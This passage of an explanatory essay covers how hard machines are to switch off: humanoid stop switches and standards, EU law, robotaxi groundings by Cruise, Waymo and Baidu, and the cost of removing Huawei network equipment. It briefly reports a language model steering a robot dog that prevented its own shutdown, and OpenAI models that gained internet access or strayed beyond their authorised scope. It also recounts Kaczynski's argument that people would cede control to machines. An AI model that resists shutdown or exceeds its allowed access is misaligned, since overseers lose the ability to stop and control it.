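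The electric motors can also provide some resistance without any software. Connecting a motor's terminals together makes it harder to turn, so a relay could connect them as it cut the power, crudely damping the legs' movement. How much this would soften the fall depends on the motors and gears, and it wouldn't keep the robot upright.

The software that decides what the robot does can also interfere with a shutdown. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steering a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials. A switch that cuts the power independently of the software doesn't rely on the model's compliance.

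A hardware switch is therefore worth having even on a biped, though it does nothing to prevent the fall, and someone has to be able to reach it. Kangaroo has a stop button on its body and another on a remote control. Its documentation tells users to keep clear of the robot when they activate the stop, which is much easier with the remote. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, written for a four-legged robot with a stop button at the rear, tells users to allow up to about a metre for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes. If the robot is moving away, a person may reasonably prefer to get clear of it rather than follow it to press the button.

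### A draft standard for factories

In September 2025, a report on humanoid standards from the engineering association IEEE (2025) concluded that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing. Standards bodies are working on a replacement standard for industrial sites, ISO 25785-1. It covers mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to wheeled and legged robots, including bipeds and four-legged ones.

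MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1* invited British comments on the original proposal for the standard until 12 April 2025, and ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* lists a working draft that June. A parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. By June 2026 the document had reached the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. It normally needs at least one more round of comments and voting before publication, so manufacturers can't yet certify a humanoid to it.

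The scope published by ISO, the international standards organisation, is also narrow. It is limited to industrial environments, defined as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The draft therefore wouldn't cover most of the parks and shops that have been buying humanoids, and it explicitly leaves out homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls. A planned second part will deal with fitting the covered robots into particular workplaces.

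For consumer and household robots, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, which it first published in 2014, more than a decade before 1X opened orders for NEO. A newer project, ISO 25874, would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, including those used outside industrial sites by people of any age or ability. ISO still lists it as a working draft, an earlier stage than the factory standard has reached. Home humanoids are therefore reaching buyers before there is an agreed way for them to stop.

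### What European law requires

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main European law here is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked to delay the regulation's cybersecurity rules until December 2027 because the technical standards weren't ready. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists changes up to 27 July 2026 and shows no postponement.

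The European Union regulation's general section on stopping, which includes emergency stops, doesn't apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery. Instead, self-propelled machinery must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely at every speed, load and slope the maker allows for. This requirement suits a biped better than a simple demand to cut the power, because it rules out a stop that causes a dangerous fall, but it gives the maker little help in deciding how to comply.

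Mobile machines that work autonomously have further requirements:

- They have to work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the maker's risk assessment.
- Where relevant, they need a function that lets a remote supervisor stop or start them, or move them to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor has to be able to see the machine and the area it works in, directly or by camera.
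- If they have such a function, they mustn't be able to operate while it is inactive.
- Their own control system has to carry out the safety functions, even when the order comes from the supervisor.

The last requirement raises the same difficulty as the Siemens cell, because a biped needs its control system to stay standing. The regulation also requires an independent assessment of machinery that uses AI in safety-related functions, according to the European trade unions' statement in CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*. A learned controller that brings a humanoid to a safe stop would probably need such an assessment.

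Home robots may be partly exempt from these rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, excluded household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Lawmakers may have changed that wording before adopting the regulation, and it isn't obvious that a humanoid counts as a household appliance.

The EU AI Act is more explicit about stopping. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. "High-risk" is a legal class that includes AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III and some AI used in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

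In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these obligations. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

The same amendment removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 of the AI Act applies directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer shouldn't, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They should include some version of the stop provision, because the amendment requires them to reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14.

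So for about a year and a half, a new factory humanoid in the EU could be subject to the Machinery Regulation's general rules without the additional AI requirements. Article 14 can still apply directly to a robot if its AI serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III. These include emotion recognition, so a companion robot that detects its owner's mood might need a stop function under the AI Act from December 2027, even if a robot that only folds laundry doesn't.

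## Grounding robotaxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo's stalled cars in 2025

A car that loses power doesn't fall over, so it is easier to stop than a biped, but it may stop somewhere dangerous. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the clearest example of robots in public use that an authority has turned off. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a San Francisco company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). Three days later Cruise told federal regulators it was halting its driverless cars across the United States.

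### The collision and the day after

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the report also reveals nothing about GM's internal discussions.

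At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had stepped into a San Francisco crossing against the signal, and its driver fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software misread the collision as a side impact, after which it would try to pull over out of traffic, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

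The dragging therefore resulted from a safety routine. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but not when someone is under the car.

Cruise's managers spent that night trying to correct early news reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. The company had a video that proved the reports wrong, but the version it showed journalists ended before the Cruise car reached the pedestrian. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met regulators later that morning.

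Cruise staff met the mayor's office, the federal road safety agency NHTSA and the DMV, and didn't mention the dragging at any of the three meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but they said a poor internet connection made the video freeze or go blank. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at that meeting said they had played the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

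That afternoon the city's transport, police and fire officials watched the video several times without technical trouble. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise staff said yes. The DMV later said it had learned about the movement from another government agency.

### From the suspension to the end of the service

The rest of the grounding went as follows:

- 10 October: The DMV asked for video from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it footage from six, without the angles that best showed the dragging. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day.
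- 16 October: DMV and highway patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them. NHTSA opened an investigation.
- 24 October: Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the DMV's director to ask for another way to resolve the matter. At 10:28 a.m. the DMV emailed the suspension order, which took effect at once.
- 27 October: Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets.
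- 2 November: Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driving systems.
- Later in November: Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reports.
- 14 December: Cruise announced that it was cutting about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its workforce.

The recall was carried out through a software update, which Cruise had already written and promised to install before driverless service resumed. The update would have kept the car still after the collision. In January 2024 Cruise disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.

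Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", meaning that Cruise's silence had caused it. The silence made things worse, but the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' performance as a separate reason. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning.

The suspension, which took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads, had no fixed length, and the DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to get its permits back. Cruise never reopened its driverless service. Its owner, GM, ended the service in December 2024, more than 13 months after the suspension, by announcing that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

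### Why Cruise was easy to ground

The DMV took 22 days to decide, but then it needed only to send Cruise an email. It can suspend a permit immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public, and driving without the permit is illegal. Cruise ran all the cars, so the DMV had to notify only one company. If 950 households had each owned one of the cars, as they own their Roombas, the DMV would have had to reach all of them or rely on the maker to disable the cars. Cruise could also call its cars in over a data link. Its passengers could take a taxi, a bus or a Waymo robotaxi instead.

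San Francisco had much less control over driverless cars than the state did. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) explains that two state bodies, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), had overlapping authority over the cars. The city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before letting the services expand. Residents who wanted the cars gone therefore had to persuade a state agency.

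The order was also narrow. It applied only in California, still allowed Cruise to test cars there with a safety driver, and didn't affect other companies. Cruise itself chose to stop its driverless cars in Arizona and Texas. Waymo kept its permits and went on carrying passengers in San Francisco.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Two years later, many of Waymo's cars stalled during a blackout in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a failure at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, affecting about 130,000 customers (Fortune, 2025). *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that robotaxis stalled in intersections and blocked main roads, and that at least one city official said they had impeded emergency vehicles. It is unclear from public accounts how many cars stalled or how much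 time any ambulance or fire engine lost.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers were stuck too, but the company has an interest in this explanation. Waymo also acknowledged that its own cars had added to the congestion.

At a dead traffic light, a Waymo car is supposed to do this:

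1. It treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.
2. If its software is confident that it can cross safely, it crosses.
3. If not, it sends a "confirmation check" to a human agent, along with views from its cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect.
4. It waits for the agent's answer before going on.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that, by Waymo's count, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation checks, and some cars had to wait for an answer.

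A small queueing model shows how quickly this can go wrong. If $c$ agents each need $s$ minutes per request, together they can answer $c/s$ requests a minute. When cars send $\lambda$ requests a minute and $\lambda$ is larger than $c/s$, the number of cars waiting after $t$ minutes is

$$Q = \left(\lambda - \frac{c}{s}\right)t.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten agents each take a minute to answer a request. On a normal evening two requests arrive each minute, and the agents are mostly idle. If 30 arrive each minute for ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting at the end, and the last one waits 20 minutes for an answer. Even if requests then drop back to two a minute, clearing the queue takes 25 minutes.

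Ordinary requests have unrelated causes, such as a double-parked van or a closed lane, so they rarely arrive at the same time. A blackout can cause hundreds of cars to send the same request at once, which is far too many for a team sized for normal days.

The average load may still have been manageable. If the 7,000 crossings took place over six hours (a guess), there were about 19 a minute, and if one in ten led to a request, agents received about two requests a minute. The problem was therefore probably that requests came in bunches, a much larger share of crossings led to requests, or the connection was slow. techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* notes that sending camera views takes bandwidth that may be scarce in a power cut, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too.

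Smith writes in a comment for Stanford CIS that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing them might mean moving particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrived wouldn't necessarily do that, because an agent could clear a car to go while another was still blocking it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the stalling an "operational management failure". Each car's behavior was defensible on its own, and testing one car at one dead traffic light wouldn't have revealed the problem.

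Waymo eventually paused its service in the affected area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in phases to avoid adding to the congestion, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The company also began a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively.

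Confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages, so Waymo had some reason to keep them. Fewer checks should shorten queues, but would also give people fewer chances to catch mistakes. The Cruise car in 2023 pulled over on its own, and the remote agent intervened only after its second stop. Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, want companies to be required to get extra permits as their fleets grow, according to LexisNexis. That would at least require them to show how their remote support handles hundreds of cars in trouble at once.

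### A hundred stalled cars in Wuhan

A similar stall happened in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, without a power cut. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on busy roads in Wuhan. The service had more than 1,000 cars there, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into traffic. HotNews.ro's *Zeci de robotaxiuri s-au oprit în mijlocul drumului într-un oraș din China* (2026) cites local reports that some passengers stayed in their cars for almost two hours.

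Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. 凤凰网 reports that the cars stalled because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a routine that stops a car where it is. It also reports several rear-end collisions. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (FintecDaily, 2026) says Baidu hadn't published the cause by early September, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

If that explanation is right, the Wuhan stall shows a drawback of the central link that helps an operator ground its fleet. While the link works, the operator can send cars to the kerb and then to a depot, as Waymo did in San Francisco, but if it fails, the cars may all stop wherever they are. So cutting the connection would be a bad way to ground a fleet, much as cutting the power is a bad way to stop a walking robot. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle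 a lost connection sensibly by themselves.

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. Some returned to service in August, but only in outlying districts, where one user waited a long time after trying to book and never got a car. At its peak the service averaged 20 rides per car per day, so grounding about 1,000 cars removed around 20,000 rides a day. That is few for a city of more than 13 million people, which helps explain how the service could stay shut for four months.

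The Chinese authorities also acted against more than one operator. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that they suspended robotaxi authorisations nationwide for several months after the incidents and restored them in July.

### Waymo after Cruise

Waymo's US fleet has grown much larger than Cruise's was. It had over 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin, with smaller fleets elsewhere. The published figures total at least 3,600, nearly four times the number of cars Cruise recalled.

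September 2026 was Waymo's busiest month in California, with 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The count comes from data Waymo must report to the California Public Utilities Commission.

The national total is less certain. California's roughly 2,100 cars gave about 51,000 rides a day, or 24 each. If cars in other states were equally busy, a fleet of 3,600 would give around 610,000 rides a week. The 4 million rides a month in Herger's headline, which ends with a question mark, would be over 900,000 a week, or about 37 a day for each of 3,600 cars. That looks high unless the fleet is much larger than Bloomberg's minimum estimates.

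Demand for robotaxis clearly continued after Cruise, and Waymo's growth suggests that passengers wanted robotaxis rather than Cruise in particular. That growth doesn't prove that Cruise's customers switched, because Waymo was already expanding and might have grown anyway. Similarly, iRobot's decline in the robot vacuum market left room for Roborock. A regulator that grounds one company for a bad safety record may even help the technology if a safer competitor takes over the customers.

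### A partial grounding in November 2026

California has since grounded part of Waymo's service. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on 11 November.

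Waymo stopped its freeway rides that same day in all five regions that had them, including in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the order didn't apply. It still carries passengers on city streets. The DMV says Waymo must demonstrate "effective corrective actions" before the ban is lifted, according to HeadTopics' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. In late November there was no date for freeway rides to resume, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*.

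The company had already paused freeway rides in May over similar trouble with construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, but the problem came back within months. Grounding gives an operator time to fix a fault, but the regulator still has to judge whether the fix works.

The freeway ban shows that the DMV can still use permits to restrict a fleet several times the size of Cruise's. However, it restricted Waymo less than it had restricted Cruise in 2023. One possible reason is that a complete ban would now inconvenience too many people. Another is that the companies' faults differed. Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones, which a freeway ban deals with directly. The DMV had accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and a regulator that can't trust a company has less reason to leave any of its driverless cars on the road. This difference seems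 enough to explain the narrower ban, so the ban is weak evidence that Waymo's fleet has become too large for regulators to ground.

### Could California ground all of Waymo?

The legal process for suspending Waymo would be much the same as in 2023, and getting the cars off the road would be manageable if Waymo's network were working. By Bloomberg's estimates, a full suspension in California would idle about 58% of the fleet. Waymo could park those cars in phases but would need space for more than 2,000.

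Passengers would bear the larger burden, since they would need about 51,000 other rides a day. If a human driver gives 20 rides in a shift (a guess), replacing them would take about 2,550 extra shifts a day across the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. Fares and waiting times would rise for a while, but both regions are large and still have many human drivers, so they could probably cope.

That would change if robotaxis put most of those drivers out of work, because the drivers are also the backup when robotaxis are grounded. If robotaxis were giving ten times as many rides, grounding them would leave California needing more than 25,000 extra driver shifts a day, to be filled by people who had moved on to other jobs or sold their cars. A regulator that wanted to remain able to ground robotaxis could track the number of active human drivers as well as the number of robotaxis.

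Competition also makes it easier to ground a robotaxi company. When the DMV suspended Cruise, some passengers in San Francisco could switch to another robotaxi. Waymo is now the biggest company in the industry, as Dnistran writes in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. A smaller rival couldn't replace its thousands of cars overnight. If several companies shared the market evenly, a regulator could ground any one of them with less disruption to passengers, but doing so would be even further from ending robotaxis altogether.

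## Removing Huawei equipment from phone networks: the cost of taking out a system others rely on

California could probably take all of Waymo's cars off the road because people there have other ways to get around. Some writers expect people to become so dependent on the work machines do that they would leave the machines running even if the machines didn't resist being switched off.

### The dependence argument

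Samuel Butler gave an early version of this argument in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", a professor in an imaginary country thinks people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every machine at once, along with the knowledge needed to make new ones. He argues that people came to depend on machines gradually, because anyone who uses inferior machines loses out.

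His remedy is to destroy the newest machines while people can still manage without them. His side wins a civil war and destroys every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and the country gets by. People in the novel depend on machines and still manage to remove them, but Butler made up both the danger and the remedy, so the novel isn't evidence for either.

The best-known modern version is by Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with home-made bombs. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Kaczynski that he had read in a book by Kurzweil. Joy called the bombings murderous, and one of them had gravely injured a friend of his, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. It goes like this:

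1. Machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more and more.
2. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make.
3. People then depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide".
4. The machines are therefore in control, although nobody chose to hand over power and the machines never seized it.

Kaczynski also considered a future in which people keep control. Ordinary people could then switch off their own cars and computers, but a small elite would control the large systems.

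In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, Alan Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humans would still feel greatly humbled. He didn't discuss what else would stop when the power went off. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control eventually, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

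Another problem, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), is that people act slowly, so they may not know when to turn off a fast machine until it is too late. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can brake. Wiener also gives an example with a much longer delay, in which a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

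People may fail to switch off a machine even when the power cord is within reach. Wiener's factory owner didn't know that he should stop, though he could have borne the consequences. In Kaczynski's future, people may know that they should stop the machines but be unable to bear what would follow.

Step 3 is the weakest part of Kaczynski's argument because it assumes that people would turn everything off without replacing it. People who want to get rid of something they need usually replace it first. How hard that is depends on the system, and the US government has published the cost of replacing one such system, the Huawei equipment in phone networks.

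### Nearly $5 billion for telephone equipment

Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies, sold radios, switches and other hardware to phone and internet carriers, including many small American ones. US lawmakers came to see the equipment as a national security threat because the Chinese government might use it to spy on Americans or disrupt their networks. Both companies deny being a threat. The equipment isn't robotic and didn't resist removal, so the case shows only how dependence on a system affects its removal.

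The president signed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act on 12 March 2020. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, explains that the Act directs it to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of such equipment. The U.S. Code's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* limits the money to carriers with 10 million or fewer customers. An FCC order of December 2020 also requires carriers that take federal subsidies for phone and internet service to remove the equipment.

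Congress first provided $1.9 billion. This was $3.08 billion less than the carriers' approved cost estimates, which totaled $4.98 billion according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC later recalled that when it approved the applications in 2022, it could promise carriers only 39.5% of their approved costs. Level 3, a carrier outside the priority group, at first got nothing.

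The FCC uses the figure 126 for applications from carriers with two million or fewer customers. News reports often give it as the number of carriers, but one carrier can file several applications. The average estimated cost per application was somewhat under $40 million. With 39.5% funding, a carrier with a $40 million project would have had to cover the remaining $24.2 million itself or stop partway. Stopping partway brings little security, because the remaining equipment still carries people's calls.

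In December 2024 Congress let the regulator borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The regulator raised the smaller carriers' funding to 100% in April 2025, and payments on 8 May started a new one-year deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the regulator repaid the loan early, in September 2026, from an auction of radio frequencies that raised $3.572 billion. The companies that bought the frequencies in effect paid for most of the programme.

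Removal was slow even with full funding. By mid-June 2026, five weeks after the deadline and more than six years after the president signed the Act, carriers had certified the removal as complete for 53 of the 126 applications, or 42%. They had finished the final paperwork for only 12.

By 29 May 2026 the regulator had also approved a surprisingly small amount in claims, about $1.49 billion, which is less than Congress originally provided. This is partly because carriers claim costs after they incur them. But for at least the last year, something other than the size of the fund was delaying the work.

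In the latest round of progress reports, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or access to sites. The first three figures were 17%, 9% and 4% in the previous report to Congress. These increases may overstate how much conditions worsened, because carriers stop filing updates once they finish, so each new round consists increasingly of those with the hardest jobs.

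The regulator has been strict with some requests for more time and generous with most:

- On 31 March 2026 it turned down two applicants, one of them a school district in Texas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026).
- On 1 May it gave 26 companies more time, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reports.
- In June it did the same for four rural carriers (Neenan (2026), in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, names them).
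- By 13 October it had granted 14 more requests, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*.

That makes 44 extensions, though some carriers may have received more than one. Level 3 has until 27 May 2027, and its funding covers only about 30% of its estimated costs.

Checking that old equipment is gone also takes work. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that one provider couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000. The regulator proposed a $14,000 penalty for another company that refused to let inspectors in. These sums are small compared with a $40 million project, but a carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem must repay all the money it received.

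### Britain's longer deadlines

Britain gave its operators more time. In July 2020 the government banned them from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G, the newest generation of mobile network, after the end of that year, and told them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. In October 2022 it sent 35 operators legal notices that made this binding. The notices set an earlier deadline, the end of 2023, for removing Huawei equipment from the core of the network, which checks customers' identities and routes their calls and data.

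The government expected its restrictions on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Shortly before the 2020 decision, executives of the operators BT and Vodafone told a committee of MPs that they needed at least five years to replace the equipment, and that a 2023 deadline would leave customers without a signal during the work. The operators had an obvious interest in a late deadline, but the American experience since then makes their warning look reasonable.

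A late deadline also costs less, because equipment wears out anyway. If equipment that cost $K$ lasts $L$ years and the owner scraps it at age $A$, the value lost is roughly

$$K\left(1-\frac{A}{L}\right),$$

ignoring interest and labour. Suppose a 5G radio lasts ten years. Scrapping it after one year wastes 90% of its price, and scrapping it after eight wastes 20%. British operators installed their first 5G equipment in 2019, so much of it will be near the end of its life by the deadline. The price of waiting is that equipment the government considers unsafe stays in use for seven more years.

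### Why the old equipment had to keep running

A phone network can't close for repairs in the way that a shop can. People use it to call ambulances, and in a remote area there may be only one mast within range. So a carrier usually builds the new network around the old one:

1. It installs a new core, or adapts the existing one, so that both old and new masts can connect.
2. At each mast it fits new radios and the computers that control them, beside the old ones if there is room. Radios from one maker often don't work with another maker's control equipment, so it usually has to replace both.
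3. Engineers test the new equipment, including emergency calls and the handover of a moving caller from one mast to the next.
4. They move customers to the new equipment and watch for faults.
5. Only then do they switch off the old equipment, take it down and destroy it.

A carrier replacing Huawei equipment pays to run the old and new systems together for a while. If the new radios arrive six months late, the old ones stay in use for six more months, however dangerous the government thinks they are.

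The number of crews limits the speed. Take an invented carrier with 200 masts and four crews, each of which converts one mast a week. If the weather allows outdoor work for half the year, the crews convert

$$4 \times 26 = 104$$

masts a year, and the whole job takes almost two years. With a one-year deadline, 96 masts would still have old equipment when time ran out. The regulator would then have to let those masts keep running or cut off the people who use them. Extra money helps only if there are more crews to hire, and dozens of carriers with the same deadline were looking for them at once.

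So Kaczynski was right that people may be unable to immediately switch off a system they depend on. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because many American carriers have removed equipment their customers relied on without permanently cutting them off.

This evidence is seriously limited because the carriers got rid of two suppliers but kept the phone network. Nobody asked them to manage without one, and people depend on mobile networks as much as before. Kaczynski, by contrast, was writing about people who have no alternative to machines in general. The removals show that a society can change suppliers at a high but bearable cost, but they provide almost no evidence that it could give up a whole class of machine.

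### What a removal needs

The American programme had trouble at several points, and each corresponds to something that any removal needs:

- **A substitute.** Carriers could buy equipment that did the same job from other makers, though they often had to wait for it.
- **Money.** Small carriers couldn't pay for a second network themselves, and partial funding led to years of delay.
- **Time.** Even fully funded carriers needed crews, permits and good weather.
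- **An authority that can bind everyone.** If removal were voluntary, a carrier that kept its old equipment would save money, while its rivals paid for new networks. The unsafe equipment would also remain connected to everybody else's.

Wiener's problem comes before all of these, because someone first has to decide to remove the system. A committee of the US House of Representatives warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, eight years before the Act. In the meantime, carriers kept using the equipment and adding to it, which made removing it more expensive.

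Robots differ a good deal in how far they meet these conditions. The assessments here are rough judgements based on the earlier cases:

| Robots to remove | Substitute | Who bears the cost | Time needed | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums in homes | An ordinary vacuum cleaner | Households, or a government that compensates them | Days | A government, but it would have to reach millions of homes |
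| Humanoids in parks and shops | Human staff, or no show at all | The businesses | Days | A government or local authority |
| Robotaxis | Human drivers, as long as there are enough | The operator and its passengers | Days to park them, longer to replace the rides | The regulator that issues permits |
| Robots that carry warehouse shelves | Another maker's robots, or a building refitted for people on foot | The warehouse operator | Probably years | A government |

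The last row is closest to the phone networks, because Amazon would have to keep most of its more than one million robots running while it installed their replacements. Replacing 10 million vacuum robots at $300 each would cost $3 billion, which isn't far from the Huawei bill, but households could switch them off without replacing them first, since people can sweep their own floors.

### Limits on Chinese robots

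Phone equipment is also a useful precedent because some American politicians now have similar worries about Chinese robots, which carry cameras and microphones and connect to the internet. Members of Congress have proposed barring federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs.

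The regulator also has its own tool, the Covered List, whose first version in March 2021 included equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In November 2022 the regulator stopped authorising new telecom equipment from the two companies, so it could no longer be imported and sold in the US (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Expands Covered List Ban*). A rule that took effect in December 2025 also lets the regulator stop the import and marketing of listed equipment it had already authorised (FCC, 2025). The list already seems to affect some robots, since the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the regulator has granted its first robotics waiver.

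A ban on new sales is far cheaper than removal, because it needs no crews and no compensation for owners. It leaves existing machines in place, but these disappear by themselves. In the earlier model of sales and abandonment, setting yearly sales to zero gives

$$N_t = N_0(1-a)^t,$$

where $N_0$ is the installed base when the ban starts. If owners abandon 10% of their robots a year, 59% are still in use after five years. At the 34% a year implied by iRobot's utilisation figure, which is probably too high, only about 13% are. Boredom therefore helps a government that wants a type of robot gone. It was no help with phone masts, because carriers don't tire of equipment that their customers use every day.

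The US could ban Chinese humanoids before many people depend on them. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, but few of these robots do essential work. A ban would still hinder research, including some on making humanoids less dangerous. Ding et al. and Long et al. both tested ways to stop a walking robot safely on the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Laboratories that lost access to cheap Chinese robots would have to pay more for others or do fewer experiments.

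Robot vacuums are further along, and which of them count as Chinese is harder to define. By late 2025 the Chinese company Roborock claimed first place in the US, and a Shenzhen company now owns Roomba, an American brand. A ban based on a brand's home country would miss the Roomba, while one based on ownership or components might leave shops with few robot vacuums to sell.

### OpenAI's pauses: stopping before people depend on a product

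A system is much easier to stop before its release, when customers don't yet use it. OpenAI's decisions of September 2026 show this, though they concern language models rather than robots.

That month one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

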